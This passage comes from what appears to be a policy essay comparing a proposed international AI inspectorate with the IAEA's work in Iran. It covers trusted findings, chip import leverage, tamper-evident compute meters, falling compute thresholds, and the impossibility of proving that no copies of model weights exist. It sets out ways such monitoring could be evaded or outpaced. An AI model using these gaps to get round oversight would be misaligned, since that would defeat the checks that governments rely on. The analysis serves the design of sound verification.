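Brundage's more favourable reading also starts with Iran. Hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about the country, even during the bombing. Governments disagreed about what inspectors could not easily see, such as whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. Brundage thinks an AI agency could provide similarly trusted facts. He also thinks most governments share some interests, such as not losing control of AI and not making biological weapons easier to build. If each government knew that the others were meeting basic safety standards, it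 would feel less pressure to lower its own. Brundage expects such an agency to oversee the ten largest data centres much better than the top hundred or thousand, and does not expect it to prevent every crisis.

Belfield relies more on the argument that an agency able to cut off chip imports would have more influence over importers than the IAEA has over a country like Iran. But a state would keep the chips it already had, and Merovia could complete four of its five paths without importing any.

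Wasil mainly worries about whether governments act on what inspectors find, and Brundage about whether they believe it. The Iranian case supports both concerns. A trusted finding is most useful when governments have time to argue about their response, as they did for years over Iran's enrichment. They would have much less time in an AI case. Daley warns that if inspectors detect a forbidden training run only after the state has finished it and copied the model, they provide information but no warning. Governments would therefore have to agree on responses beforehand. Daley suggests a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, followed by steps such as tighter inspections or the loss of market access.

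### What better tools could repair

Better tools could help most with the problem of permitted and forbidden work running on the same machines, at least at declared sites. Researchers know roughly what they need: meters that show tampering, records that link one job to another, and checks that reveal few secrets. They could test these before any treaty exists. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley wants AI companies, chip makers and governments to do something similar in much shorter cycles.

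The tools may still come too late. By the earlier estimate, meters inside chips would take at least five and a half years to develop and spread widely. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, it would fall about 400-fold in that time. An ability that takes a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today would then take a run below the draft treaty's reporting threshold.

Tools could also improve the analysis of loops. Software could recalculate every path whenever a better model appeared, and continuous monitoring could shorten the time to detection. Neither would stop a capable model from speeding up the work that leads to the next one. That speedup comes from the model's capabilities, and inspectors could limit it only by controlling who used such models and how many chips those users had.

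The loss of conservation also comes from the nature of software, which can be copied. Better security can make the first unauthorised copy less likely, and fingerprints can help identify a copy that someone finds, but no instrument can show that no other copies exist. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to rely on preventing theft far more than the IAEA does.

The remaining failures are political. Even with a perfect meter, a leading state could refuse to accept the same analysis as everyone else, a war could keep inspectors out of a site, and a veto could block action by the Security Council.
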